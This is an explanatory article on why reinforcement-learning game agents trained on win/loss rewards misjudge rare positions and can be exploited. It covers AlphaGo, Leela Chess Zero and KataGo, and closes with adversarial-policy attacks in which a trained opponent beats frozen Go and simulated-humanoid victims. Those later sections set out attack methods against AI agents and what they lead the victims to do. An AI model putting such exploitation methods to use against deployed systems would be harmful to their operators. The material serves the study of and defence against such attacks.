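# How reinforcement learning agents trained on final outcomes fail and are exploited

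## Learning from wins and losses, and what it means to exploit an agent

Some game-playing programs that beat the best human players lose to opponents that ordinary amateurs beat. In the best-known case, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

Programs like KataGo learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, today usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. Most strong agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of how well the game will go from the current position.

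### Final-outcome and dense rewards

The reward in board games is usually very sparse. The agent gets z = +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the end of the game, and nothing for the moves before that. There is also no discount, the factor by which many reinforcement learning systems shrink later rewards. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) uses this setup for its program MuZero in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

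The value of a position is then the expected z. For a player who wins with probability p and never draws, that is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a 90 percent chance of winning has a value of 0.8. Only the result counts, so a win by half a point on move 300 and a win by fifty points on move 120 are both worth +1.

An agent trained on a dense reward receives it at many steps. When MuZero learned Atari video games, it received the points as it scored them, with a discount of 0.997 per step, so a point 100 steps away counted for 74 percent of its value and a point 1,000 steps away for 5 percent. A chess programmer could similarly reward the agent for every captured piece. The agent would get feedback much sooner, but captured pieces are only a rough guide to winning, and if the reward for them were large enough, the agent might take a pawn even when that allowed checkmate. The theory of reward shaping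 covers which extra rewards are safe to add. A reward for the final outcome avoids this mismatch as long as winning is all the designer wants.

Its drawback is that one number grades every move of the game. If a player makes thirty good moves, one blunder and thirty more good moves, and loses, all sixty-one positions get the label −1, and only the average over many games can show which move was at fault. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a game whose perfect strategy mathematicians already knew. Each turn, an attacker divides the pieces into two groups, a defender destroys one group, and the surviving pieces climb one level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K. A perfect defender gives each piece at level l a weight of 2^−(K−l) and destroys the heavier group. If the total weight starts below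 1, the defender can always win.

Raising K makes the games longer and the win-or-loss signal sparser, and the learning algorithms did noticeably worse at the harder settings. But Raghu and colleagues also compared a defender that learned from results with one that learned from the correct answer to each move. The defender that learned from results made more mistakes but won more often, because fewer of its mistakes lost the game. This is roughly what one should expect, since an agent rewarded only for the result learns to avoid the errors that lose games and has little incentive to avoid others.

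### One round of AlphaZero training

Most strong board-game agents of recent years follow the recipe of AlphaZero, a system built at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero starts from random play and the rules of the game. A single neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a number v (the value estimate), which should match the expected outcome z.

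The network does not choose moves alone. Before each move the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. One pass of the search starts at the present board and walks down a branch of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the value of every position along the branch. Each pass counts as one visit, and AlphaZero made 800 of them per move in training. At every fork the search takes the move with the highest score on a rule of this form:

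score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far in positions that follow the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of those visits that went to this move. The constant c starts at about 1.25 in MuZero's version. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits.

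A search can also overlook a move altogether if the move's bonus is too small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001. After 800 visits to other moves, its bonus is still only about 0.04, on a scale where a sure win is 1. If another move has a value of 0.9, the search will not have visited the neglected move, however good it is.

In self-play the program makes the moves for both sides, choosing each move in proportion to its visits and adding some random noise so that it tries unusual moves too. When the game ends, the rules give z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

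l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, so the network learns to predict without searching what the search took 800 visits to find. The third (with a different constant c) only keeps the weights small. The improved network then plays more games against itself, which also improves the search that relies on it, and the cycle repeats. For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 21 million games and 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions. The chess version trained for nine hours and then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the older type.

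Those older programs use minimax, which assumes that the opponent will find the best reply and gives a move the value of that reply. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains that their programmers insisted on trying every move because a harmless-looking move may begin a deep attack. AlphaZero's search skips most moves and averages over the ones it tries. Silver and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that a neural network makes scattered errors, which tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root of the search tree.

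Averaging has a drawback, although the defence of it is good and the results support it. Suppose nine of the opponent's ten replies leave the agent at +0.8 and the tenth wins outright for the opponent. Minimax scores the position −1, while an average over equal visits scores it +0.62. More search corrects this, since visits shift towards the winning reply once the search has found it, but the correction takes time, especially if the network gave that reply a low probability.

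### Near-term play

Near-term play covers situations where the next few moves must be exact, such as a capture, a race or a mating attack. A player with a large advantage can usually choose among many decent moves, but in these situations one mistake reverses the result.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measure how often a wrong move changes the outcome of a game. They define a position's critical rate as the share of moves, excluding the best one, that would flip the outcome. They sampled about 20,000 chess positions at each of several settings and used Stockfish, searching some 20 half-moves deep, as a substitute for perfect judgement. In about 40 to 50 percent of the positions the critical rate was above 0.9, so nearly every move but the best one changed who was winning. Deeper into the game, the positions fell into two groups, with rates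 either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Stockfish is not perfect, and the measure counts only who stands better, so a slip from slightly ahead to slightly behind also counts as a flip. Even so, chess seems to alternate between stretches where almost any move preserves the outcome and stretches where very few do.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, describe a trap as one wrong move after which the opponent has a fairly simple win. Such traps were abundant even in grandmaster games, and some were only a few moves deep. Searches that average results tend to misjudge them, according to earlier work reviewed by Nguyen and Ramanujan. Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that in artificial games where every move but one loses, extra search can make the choice of move worse. Their theorem requires a setting so extreme that the search spreads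 its visits almost evenly, so it has little direct bearing on AlphaZero, but their experiments suggest that the effect occurs in a range of these artificial games.

### Indifference and misjudgement

When a strong agent plays a move that looks foolish, one of two quite different things may have happened.

The move may give up something that people care about but the reward does not count, such as a wider margin or a quick finish. In that case the agent is indifferent to giving it up. Its value estimate is right, because it was winning before the move and is still winning after it. The agent has made no mistake by the standard of its training, and more training on the same reward does not push it to change.

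The agent may instead have misjudged the position, with a value estimate near +1 in a game that is in fact lost. The reward measures the right thing, but the agent has failed to predict it.

Indifference to the margin of victory can look like misjudgment from the outside, but we can distinguish them by comparing the agent's value estimate with the true result. Indifference alone should never lose a game, because a move that truly endangers the win lowers the expected z, and an agent with accurate estimates would avoid it. An agent that loses from a winning position has therefore misjudged something or not searched far enough ahead. Indifference can still do damage indirectly, because an agent that gives away its margin has less room for error when it does misjudge a position.

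### Why agents judge rare positions badly

A network has far fewer weights than Go has positions, so it cannot get every value right. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, write the error of a value estimate as a weighted sum over positions s:

error = Σ μ(s) · [true value(s) − estimated value(s)]²

The weight μ(s) is usually the share of time the agent spends in position s while following its own policy. All positions share the same network parameters, so making one estimate more accurate generally makes others less accurate, and training favours accuracy in the positions that occur most often.

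Their textbook example is a walk along 1,000 numbered squares. The walker starts at square 500 and jumps up to 100 squares left or right at random, and the only rewards are −1 for leaving on the left and +1 for leaving on the right. The learner must give a single value to each block of 100 squares. In the leftmost block, the walker visits square 100 more than three times as often as square 1, so the block's value is too high for the squares near the edge. The training has still worked correctly, and the estimate is close to the best available given where the walker spends its time.

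In a game the imbalance can be far larger. Suppose a network is completely wrong about one kind of position, predicting +1 where the truth is −1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible. If the position turns up once in a million self-play games of 200 moves each, it adds 4 / 200,000,000, or 0.00000002, to the average error. AlphaZero's Go training used about 2.9 billion sampled positions, and at that rate around 14 of them would have been of this kind. If an opponent can bring the position about in every game, the same network's mistake becomes a million times more frequent and decides every game.

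Errors in rare positions have little effect on an agent's overall results, but they aren't inevitable. A network may judge an unseen position quite well because it resembles common ones. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) give direct evidence in *Approximate Exploitability* that such errors do occur. They trained their own copy of AlphaZero on Go, then trained a second agent to beat it. The second agent learned to play on until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ends the game, and the AlphaZero copy lost on the count. Until the end, its value estimate had been 1.0, a certain win. Its network also gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly explored it. In one case, a longer search lowered the value of passing to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the program still passed because that move had already collected the most visits.

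Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the copy had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play, when it played almost at random, and had since forgotten how to evaluate them. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The example also has a weakness, because human players would have taken the dead stones off the board and given AlphaZero the game, so it misjudged a quirk of computer scoring.

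Ordinary testing, like training, tends to miss rare situations. To be confident that an agent fails less often than once in a million games, a tester has to watch at least a million games. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand for 300,000 episodes, and found that a typical one then fell about once in 110,000 random trials. They next trained a failure predictor on data from earlier in training, when falls were more common, and used it to choose the starting postures. With this method they found a fall after about 33 trials, some 3,100 times faster. Their agents were rewarded for standing and had no opponent. Agents can therefore neglect rare situations even when the reward does not come only at the end, so a weakness in rare positions is not by itself evidence against rewarding only final outcomes.

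Which positions an agent rarely sees in training depends on its opponent. In the attacker-defender game, Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against a perfect attacker and then tested them against a different attacker that was easier to beat in theory. The defenders did worse. They had learned to handle the positions that the perfect attacker produced, and the weaker attacker produced different ones.

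### Exploitability

The standard measure of how much an opponent could gain from such weaknesses is exploitability. For a policy π it is

exploitability(π) = v* − min over b of v(π, b)

Here v* is the value of the game when both sides play perfectly, and v(π, b) is the average result of π against an opponent b. The minimum is over all possible opponents, and the policy that achieves it is the best response to π. A policy with exploitability zero may not beat weak opponents by a wide margin, but no opponent can push its average result below v*.

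In rock-paper-scissors, for example, perfect play is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and v* is 0. Suppose a player instead chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses with rock (0.4), draws with paper and wins with scissors (0.3), for an average loss of 0.1 per round. An opponent who always plays rock would break even on average, and one who always plays scissors would lose 0.1 per round. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

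Constant paper beats the 0.4-rock player but is a very poor strategy in general. It loses every round to constant scissors, which the 0.4-rock player beats by 0.1. This pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, is called non-transitivity. It explains the opening puzzle, where the victim of an attack corresponds to the 0.4-rock player, the attacker to constant paper and the amateur to constant scissors. An opponent can be the best response to one player and still do very badly against everyone else.

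Exploitability is less informative for Go and chess. These games have no chance or hidden information, so if a sequence of moves beats an agent that always makes the same move in the same position, it will beat that agent every time. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one subtle exploitable flaw therefore has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns. Researchers also can't compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has around 10^170 positions. Instead, they train an opponent to approximate the best response, and report how often it wins and how much training it needed.

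The result is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because an attack can prove that a weakness exists but its failure proves very little. Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker beat an early version of their AlphaZero copy but found no weakness in later versions, though these were still weak by the standards of chess programs. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so never received any reward to learn from.

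### The usual attack

Wang and colleagues set out the rules that most of this work follows. The attacker trains one agent, the adversary, against another, the victim. The adversary can make only legal moves and cannot alter what the victim sees or choose the victim's moves. The victim's policy stays fixed, as it does when a company or a hobbyist releases a finished network. This makes the adversary's task much easier, because it can treat the victim as part of the environment and train with ordinary reinforcement learning.

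The attacker may also query the victim's network with any position and read its move probabilities and value estimate, but may not look at its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. The adversary uses it in its tree search to model the victim's likely replies, whereas AlphaZero's search models the opponent as a player like itself.

A high win rate under these rules is not enough to show an exploit, because the adversary might simply be the better player. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, meaning a third player who loses to the victim but beats the adversary. They also track how much training and search the adversary uses, to rule out the trivial "attack" of training a copy of the victim for longer or letting it search further ahead.

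## AlphaGo and Leela Chess Zero: careless winning moves and a lost game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. A final-outcome reward depends only on who scores more, so an agent trained on it has no reason to hold on to points it doesn't need to win.

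Suppose such an agent is ahead and has two candidate moves. Move A wins by half a point with probability 99.0 percent, and move B wins by twenty points with probability 98.5 percent. On the scale from −1 to +1, their values are 0.98 and 0.97, so the agent plays A. If both estimates are right, A is the better choice because it wins five more games in every thousand, though most people would play B.

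But the network rates A only half a percentage point above B, so if it overrates A by more than that compared with B, A is the worse move. A's half-point lead on the board also leaves no room for later mistakes. Suppose that in a share q of games the network has overlooked something worth two points, and that the agent loses those games after A but still wins them after B. A's winning chance is then 0.99 × (1 − q), which drops below 98.5 percent once q exceeds about 0.005, or one game in 200. If q is one game in 50, A wins 97 percent of the time and B still wins 98.5 percent.

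A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread on a Go forum, made much the same point and proposed that the program take the larger margin whenever this lowers its winning probability only slightly, for example by 0.01 percent, since spare points are a buffer against blind spots. That threshold is too strict to change the choice between A and B. Rewarding the margin alone would be worse. A gamble with a 30 percent chance of winning by 60 points and a 70 percent chance of losing by 5 has an average margin of +14.5, so an agent that maximised the average would choose it over a certain win by 5.

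Some careless moves give up points without making the win safer. Michael Redmond, an American Go professional, reviewed games that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against itself. He often found that the winner led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves left but won by only half a point. The leading side never lost a game this way. When several moves all win for certain, their values are equal and the reward gives no reason to prefer one of them. Agents dawdle for the same reason, since the reward does not depend on how long the win takes.

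Opponents and observers can easily misread this habit. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. Andy Okun reported from the match in Wuzhen, China, that DeepMind had found the new version could give the previous year's version a handicap of three free stones. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, cautioned that this might not carry over to handicaps between people. Professional players suggested that one reason might be that a program that starts three stones ahead may play slowly and let its opponent catch up.

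### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. It had separate networks for its policy and its value estimate. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won the first three.

IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo, playing Black, was ahead in game 4 when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones at move 78. According to messages from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79. Its value network still put its chances of winning at around 70 percent, and that estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s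 ultimate challenge* (2016).

AlphaGo lost this game because it misjudged the position, not because it was indifferent to the margin of victory. It estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent, so it was not choosing between safe wins.

Google reported after the match that, according to DeepMind's data, move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, in which the factor c grows slowly with the number of visits, a move with that probability would have a bonus of only about 0.1 even after 100,000 visits to the position had gone to other moves. AlphaGo's rule differed in its details but had a similar effect, so, as a contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* concluded, few of the program's searches can have included the wedge before Lee played it. After he played it, AlphaGo could search the position directly, but according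 to Aja Huang, one of its programmers, the policy network did not guide that search to the right continuation.

AlphaGo probably had a correct answer to the wedge. Redmond called the move brilliant on the day. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that after reviewing the game with members of the DeepMind team, Redmond concluded that the wedge did not work and that AlphaGo had lost by answering it wrongly. If Redmond is right, AlphaGo's favourable estimate may have been correct until it chose move 79. The failure was then in near-term play, because the search missed the few exact moves that would have kept the advantage.

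AlphaGo played worse once its estimated chance of winning had fallen. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) identifies moves 87 and 161 as threats that an opponent can easily refute and that lose points or spoil later chances. The researcher Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, offered the explanation that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, the program turns to moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one correct answer.

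The averaging in the tree search makes this worse. Suppose the sound moves each win 15 percent of the time, while a crude threat wins only if the opponent misses the obvious reply. If 20 percent of the search's visits still go to other replies, the threat's average win rate is 20 percent and it looks like the best move. But a professional always gives the obvious reply, so the threat loses. The final-outcome reward adds to the problem because a loss by one point and a loss by twenty both score −1, so the agent isn't penalized for the points a failed threat throws away.

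### What DeepMind changed

Hassabis told reporters after the game that the team did not yet know what had happened and would analyse it back in Britain (The Korea Times, 2017). In a statement carried by beSUCCESS, Silver said that because AlphaGo improves through self-play, it is hard to know where the holes in its knowledge are, and that internal tests alone rarely find them.

The team already called these weaknesses "delusions". Silver said in a later interview that AlphaGo misunderstood the position in about one game in five, and that the misunderstanding could last for tens of moves. He had therefore predicted a 4–1 result.

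Game 5 shows how hard a delusion is to recognise. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, and commentators wondered whether it had blundered again. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), who had access to the program's data, found in their commentary *Game 5* that the estimated winning chance had barely moved. The estimate rose above 70 percent by move 68, after AlphaGo had taken a large profit elsewhere, and reached 92 percent by move 144. Lee resigned at move 280. According to Silver, the team believed until the last few moves that the program was deluded again. The estimate had looked healthy in game 4 too, so a high estimate could not rule out a delusion. The win does not prove that the exchange was good either, since Lee helped with a timid move at 79.

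DeepMind's main change was to rely less on human games. AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, trained both of its networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, and it needed a tenth of the computation. AlphaGo Zero then started from random play, with no human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver says in *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM) that the team had collected 100 delusions, positions that AlphaGo misjudged. By the end of its training, AlphaZero judged all of them correctly, without special training on them. When the team restarted the process from new random weights, the same delusions disappeared in roughly the same order. Silver's explanation is that an agent that expects to win and then loses has found an error, which enough further training will remove.

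This is good evidence that self-play repairs many errors without help. But DeepMind already knew about the 100 positions, and a program that passes such a test can still misjudge positions that nobody has collected. As Silver acknowledges, his argument holds exactly for an agent that stores a separate value for every position. It isn't guaranteed to hold for a network that shares parameters across positions and reaches only some positions in self-play. The later defeats of AlphaZero-style Go programs, including Timbers and colleagues' own copy, suggest that self-play does leave some errors unrepaired in such networks.

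DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017 and did not release its networks, so outsiders have had to study programs built with the same methods.

### Search traps

The chess version of AlphaGo's problem is older than neural-network programs. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a player "at risk" if some available move would let the opponent force a win within k half-moves (one player's turn each). They call the position after that move a level-k search trap.

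They examined the board after 15, 31, 47 and 63 half-moves in 200 grandmaster games. After 47 half-moves, roughly 12 percent of the boards had a trap of level 5 or lower. They argue that such traps are much rarer in Go because territory all over the board decides the result, whereas checkmate can end a chess game at once.

They then tested UCT, a tree search from which AlphaZero's descends. It averages results and favours promising moves in the same way, but it has no network, and judges a new position by playing random moves from it until the game ends. On four boards, each with a trap of a different depth, UCT gave these values to the move it liked best and to the move that led into the trap:

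| Trap level | Preferred move | Trap move | True value of trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT rates the losing move almost as highly as the preferred one. To test whether UCT had simply visited the losing move too rarely, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and gave it ten times as many positions as minimax needs to find the forced win. At level 3 the estimate quickly fell to −1, but at level 5 it stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 the search found the win only in some runs. Minimax always finds a win that short because it tries every move, whereas UCT, in a level-5 trap, spent nearly 70 percent of its effort searching beyond the depth of the winning sequence, along lines that seemed promising.

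Random games are a poor way to evaluate chess positions, and a better evaluation might fix the problem. The same researchers tested this in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* by replacing the random games with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. The search became far stronger than ordinary UCT, but with 50,000 iterations it only matched a minimax search that looked two half-moves ahead with the same function. The researchers also looked for "soft traps", moves after which the opponent can force a large advantage instead of an immediate win, and found at least one in 52 percent of 50 grandmaster games.

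*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) provides evidence on the other side. It set out to handle traps in Breakthrough, a game in which each side races to get a piece across the board, but could not construct an example that needed its method. Simple measures were enough, such as playing an immediate win when one exists, blocking the opponent's immediate win, and preferring good captures. A search that records proven wins and losses exactly, instead of averaging them with other results, also handled shallow traps.

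AlphaZero's success at chess is further evidence of this, since a trained network can identify many dangerous positions in a single evaluation and direct the search to the right reply. The search can still fail when the network gives the decisive reply such a low probability that the search neglects it, and an opponent who knows where this happens can aim for those positions.

### Leela Chess Zero's won endings

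Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that volunteers began training in 2018 with AlphaZero's method. Users said its early versions were "trolling" in winning endings because they moved pieces back and forth, gave some away, or promoted a pawn to a knight or bishop when a queen would have finished the game quickly.

When the program is a queen ahead, nearly every legal move wins, and the network's estimates for those moves are all close to +1. The true differences between the moves are smaller than the network's errors, so the program chooses among them almost arbitrarily.

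In chess, aimless moves can turn a win into a draw, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose the program has used thirty of the fifty and needs fifteen more to give checkmate. It can safely make aimless moves until only fifteen remain. An agent with accurate estimates would start to make progress at that point, because another aimless move would sharply reduce its estimated chance of winning. But a checkmate fifteen moves away is 29 half-moves deep, which is far for a selective search to look. If the network also evaluates the position as a plain win, the program may keep making aimless moves until it can no longer give checkmate in time.

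The project addressed these faults with two separate repairs. The first used endgame tables, which hold the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. When a self-play game reached a position in the tables, the project trained the network on the table's result instead of the game's actual result. If the players had drawn a winning endgame, the network still learned that the position was a win. This makes the value estimate more accurate but doesn't train the network to win faster. It may even remove an incentive to do so, because a draw caused by delay no longer lowers the value of the positions before it.

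The second fix, in 2020, added a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. When the program is clearly winning, its search gives a small bonus to moves that shorten the game, and when it is clearly losing, to moves that prolong it. The bonus is capped, so it mostly decides between moves of nearly equal value and cannot outweigh a real difference in winning chances. By 2024 the project's strongest networks were transformers, the design that language models use, and they still predicted the number of moves remaining.

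### KataGo's score term and extra predictions

The Go program KataGo addresses indifference to the winning margin more directly. Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* how he trained it to superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. He wanted it to help people analyse their games and to play handicap games well, and a program that throws away points is less useful for both.

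KataGo's search therefore maximises the sum of two quantities. One is the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other depends on the final score difference x:

score utility = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, 19 in the standard game, and x₀ is the score the network expects at the start of the search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent curve is steep near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so KataGo gains more from a likely small improvement in score than from trying for a huge win.

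Score utility reverses the choice between the two moves from the beginning of this section. If the expected score is 10 points, c is 0.4, and we ignore uncertainty about the margin, move A, the half-point win, has a score utility of −0.12, and move B, the twenty-point win, has +0.12. Adding the values for winning gives 0.86 for A and 1.09 for B, so KataGo plays B.

The score term can affect KataGo's choice even between moves with different chances of winning. Near the expected score, one extra point adds about 0.013 to its utility, the same as two-thirds of a percentage point of winning probability. Fifty points away from the expected score, an extra point adds about an eighth as much. KataGo will therefore accept a slightly larger risk of losing for a better margin, which is a mistake if its estimates are perfect but a sensible precaution otherwise. The term also gives a losing program a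 reason to avoid pointless threats, because they waste points that now count.

Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each of the board's 361 points, in addition to the result of each self-play game. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show which part of the position was responsible, but comparing the network's ownership predictions with the final owners shows a large error in that corner and small ones elsewhere.

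To measure the benefit, Wu repeated a two-day training run without the ownership and score predictions. The resulting program was 190 Elo rating points weaker and would win about one game in four against the full version. Training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, a larger slowdown than from removing any other component he tested. Also predicting the opponent's next move sped up training by a smaller factor, 1.30. Wang and colleagues note that the ownership and next-move predictions only speed up training and play no part in choosing moves. The score prediction does affect which moves the program chooses, because the search uses it.

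Other parts of KataGo affect how it handles traps and rare positions. Its network receives information about ladders, long forced sequences in which one side threatens capture at every move, so the search does not have to rediscover them. In self-play, once the search has tried a move at the current position, it must give that move at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits. A move with a probability of 1 percent therefore gets at least four visits out of 800, even if the first one looked bad. The rule does not help with moves the search never tries, or with surprising replies deeper in the tree. Wu also made KataGo play its training games to the end instead of resigning, and started 5 percent of them with a handicap, which gives it some experience of lopsided positions.

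KataGo's denser training targets did not protect it from Wang and colleagues' adversary, which beats it using a ring of stones. Wu's experiments measured strength and training time, so they don't show whether such targets make an agent harder to exploit.

Volunteers now supply the computing power for KataGo's training. Its developers were still releasing new versions in August 2026, and a recent one added support for transformer networks. Strong players can still beat it with a modest head start. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against it with a two-stone handicap, apparently by ordinary good play.

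## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that fall over

Lee Sedol needed world-class skill to find a weakness in AlphaGo, but an opponent can also be trained to find such weaknesses without playing well at all. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) first showed this with simulated robots, and the later attacks on Go programs use essentially the same method.

### The contests

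Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had trained the victim agents at the AI company OpenAI for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Each agent controls a humanoid body in a physics simulator, with two legs and 17 motorised joints, and its policy sets how hard to drive every joint at each time step. The agent observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

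Gleave and colleagues used four contests, three of them between humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, which the goalie wins by staying near the goal and keeping the ball out. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers meet in a round arena and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants has the same aim but uses four-legged bodies.

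Bansal and colleagues trained the agents in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Each agent played against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, because when it played against only the newest version, one side soon pulled ahead and the other never recovered.

Moving on two legs depends almost constantly on short-term control. A running humanoid has to keep correcting its balance, and a few bad corrections make it fall, however well it was doing before.

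### How the victims were rewarded

At the end of a contest, the winner usually got +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both wrestlers got −1,000 for a draw in sumo. A blocker that stopped the runner but was not standing at the end got 0 instead of +1,000. A successful goalie got an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet. Rewards were also discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a result 500 steps away counted for about 8 percent of its value.

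A humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it can score a goal, so it would almost never see a positive reward. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a dense reward, which they phased out:

reward at step t = α · s + (1 − α) · R

Here s is the dense reward and R is the result of the contest, which is added only at the last step. The dense reward varied by contest, but generally included points for staying upright and for moving forward or towards the goal, and penalties for effort and hard impacts. The weight α fell steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. In a typical run, the dense reward was present for 10 to 15 percent of training.

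These agents learned to stand and walk from a dense reward. For the rest of their training they were rewarded for results, with a few bonuses for style, so they were not trained purely on final outcomes.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the dense reward throughout, and these lost clearly to the others. The sumo wrestlers only learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This is evidence that a permanent dense reward made the agents play worse. Gleave and colleagues attacked only the agents whose dense reward had been phased out, so it is unknown whether keeping it would have made agents easier or harder to exploit, and the experiment cannot show that the final-outcome reward caused the weakness.

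Because the bonuses rewarded blockers and goalies for staying on their feet, runners and kickers probably met few skilled opponents that lay down.

### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed and trained the adversary with proximal policy optimization, the same algorithm that had trained the victims. After each batch of contests, the algorithm makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far one update can change the policy.

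The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no bonus for standing. The attacker could watch the victim act as often as needed but could not see inside its network, which is less access than Wang and colleagues had to KataGo.

Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, between 1.5 and 3 percent as many as its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best one.

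A talk by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Policies*, gives the win rates against a typical victim in each contest. The last column comes from the paper and covers opponents that moved at random or not at all.

| Contest | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins | Random or limp opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | up to 30–50% |
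| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

In the first row, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the runner averaged +0.06 against the blocker it had trained with and −0.72 against the adversary. If self-play had reached perfect play on both sides, no new blocker could have done better than the old one. The adversary did better by 0.78, so the combined exploitability of the runner and its old blocker is at least 0.78.

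### Winning without touching the victim

The adversaries in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend drop to the ground and twist their limbs into odd positions. They never stand up or touch the victim, yet the runner falls over or the kicker fails to kick. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a striker that does "a weird little sideways dance", waves one arm and collapses.

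In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of matches, but another lost only 45 percent, fewer than against its normal opponents. The sumo result also depends on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who counted a fall before any contact as a loss instead of a draw. The change was not especially unfair to the victims, since their training had penalized a draw as heavily as a loss.

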